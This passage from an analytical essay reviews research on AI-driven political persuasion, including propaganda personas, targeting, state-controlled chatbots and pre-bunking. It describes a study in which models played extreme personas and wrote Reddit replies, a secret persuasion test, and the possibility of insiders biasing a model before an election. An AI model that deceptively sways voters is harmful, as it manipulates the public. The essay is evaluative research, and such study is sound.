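In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), the political scientists Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez expect AI to reinforce existing political habits more than it transforms them. They think that most people will still consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. They expect AI to matter most by making it easier for actors with few resources to produce content and monitor people, and by letting states that control AI development build their preferred narratives into the technology.

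These are predictions, but the first part fits the evidence well. Even the conversations with the largest immediate effects had lost most of them months later, and few people outside experiments have such conversations.

Producing propaganda also no longer takes many resources. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, ran models of up to 30 billion parameters on consumer hardware. The models played eight political personas, such as an aggressive and sarcastic far-right one, and wrote 11,520 replies to Reddit discussions. They mostly stayed in character, and the choice of persona affected the replies more than the choice of model. Their replies became more extreme when they had to answer a counter-argument.

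Olejnik did not test whether the replies persuaded anyone, and a model graded all the replies, including those it had written. The study is therefore evidence that a small group can automate a set of consistent personas. Olejnik points out that unnatural consistency could also help investigators detect them.

AI can greatly increase what an actor with few resources is able to do, yet the actor may still achieve little. The Bangladeshi operator described earlier produced hundreds of false stories with no sign of a wider audience. Bailey and Torres expect cheap chatbots to reduce the disadvantage of poorer election campaigns. This is plausible for replies to people who contact a campaign, but a poor campaign still has to pay for advertisements to attract them. The most likely result is many more small operations, which could matter in places where investigators rarely look.

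AI may help influence operations more by monitoring people's posts than by writing new ones. An operator with few staff could have a model read thousands of posts to find critics, sympathetic groups or arguments that work. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner, who said that AI tools can help foreign actors plan operations and choose audiences. American officials feared that states would use the tools this way in the midterms, but in mid-October it was unclear whether they were. Better targeting could increase the effect of each message, but no one has measured how much it has.

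State control of AI is a different kind of threat because the state does not have to attract an audience. A government could require domestic chatbots to give its version of events and block foreign ones, so that people could not compare answers. People would then get the official version whenever they asked about those events. The experiments on slanted chatbots lasted minutes, so they do not show how years of this would affect public opinion. It might change little in a country whose press and schools already promote the same version.

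### The International AI Safety Report's judgement

The *International AI Safety Report* concluded in February 2026 that AI can change people's beliefs in experiments at least as well as non-experts can, and that its real-world use for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread. The report found little systematic evidence that AI-made material worked better than human-made material outside the laboratory. Later experiments, in which AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, have made the comparison with non-experts out of date, but they don't change the report's conclusions about the real world.

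Bengio and colleagues also cite a finding that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. That is weak evidence of how much AI material there is, because readers rarely recognise AI-written text. Bengio and colleagues also give theoretical reasons to expect smaller effects in ordinary life than in experiments. Outside an experiment, people face worse consequences for being wrong and hear competing views.

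According to the report, researchers do not understand well how AI manipulation works, or whether AI can create false beliefs as easily as true ones. They need tests under realistic conditions, but deceiving people without their consent raises ethical problems, as the secret test on Reddit showed. There is also too little research on AI systems that distribute content, such as those that rank social media posts, and on how people's relationships with AI will develop.

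The last two gaps matter most for judging these threat models. Ranking systems affect how many people an operation reaches, and low reach has limited most operations so far. A person who has confided in the same chatbot for a year may respond to it very differently from someone who started using it nine minutes ago. Bengio and colleagues think the risk could rise sharply as models improve and people come to depend on them, or level off because of real-world obstacles.

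### What happens when both sides have AI?

AI can also persuade people to give up false beliefs. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4. Three exchanges reduced their belief by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect persisted two months later. The beliefs were important to the participants, so AI can change opinions people care about. The experiment had no human persuaders for comparison, so it does not show how much AI added.

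AI can also prepare people for a false claim before they hear it, which researchers call pre-bunking. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes a test on 4,293 registered American voters before the 2024 election. The researchers assigned each person one of five rumours, such as a claim about hacked elections. Some people read a short AI-written article about the rumour, and others read about remote work and city planning. They then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing news site Breitbart.

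Confidence in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among people who had read about city planning, and fell slightly among those who had read the pre-bunking article. The benefit was smaller but still present a week later. Once experts had refined the model's instructions, its articles worked as well without further human review as with it. AI therefore saved time, which matters because a rumour can spread widely before a person has written a reply.

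Defenders, like propagandists, struggle to reach people. Everyone in the treatment group received the pre-bunking article, whereas few people on social media come across a fact-check. Defenders also have to know in advance which rumour to pre-bunk. But election officials and news organisations already have audiences and can speak openly, while covert operators often have to buy or borrow one.

Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones. Platforms often reward posts that provoke anger or fear, and defenders cannot ethically use fake identities or deception. The truth also has no built-in advantage, since accuracy made little difference to persuasion in the conversation experiments.

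Rival campaigns that use equally persuasive chatbots and reach equal numbers of voters would roughly cancel each other out. But someone who controls a popular model has no such rival among its users. *AI company insiders can bias models for election*, another forum post, raises the possibility that a few people inside a company could bias its model to influence an election. The post argues for this possibility but doesn't cite a known case.

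How much competition would help depends on how users divide between models and which way each model tilts. In the earlier example, half of voters used a tilted chatbot, which moved the margin by 1 point. If 60% of those voters used that chatbot and 40% used one with an equal tilt the other way, the margin would move by only 0.2 points. If both chatbots tilted the same way, it would again move by 1 point.
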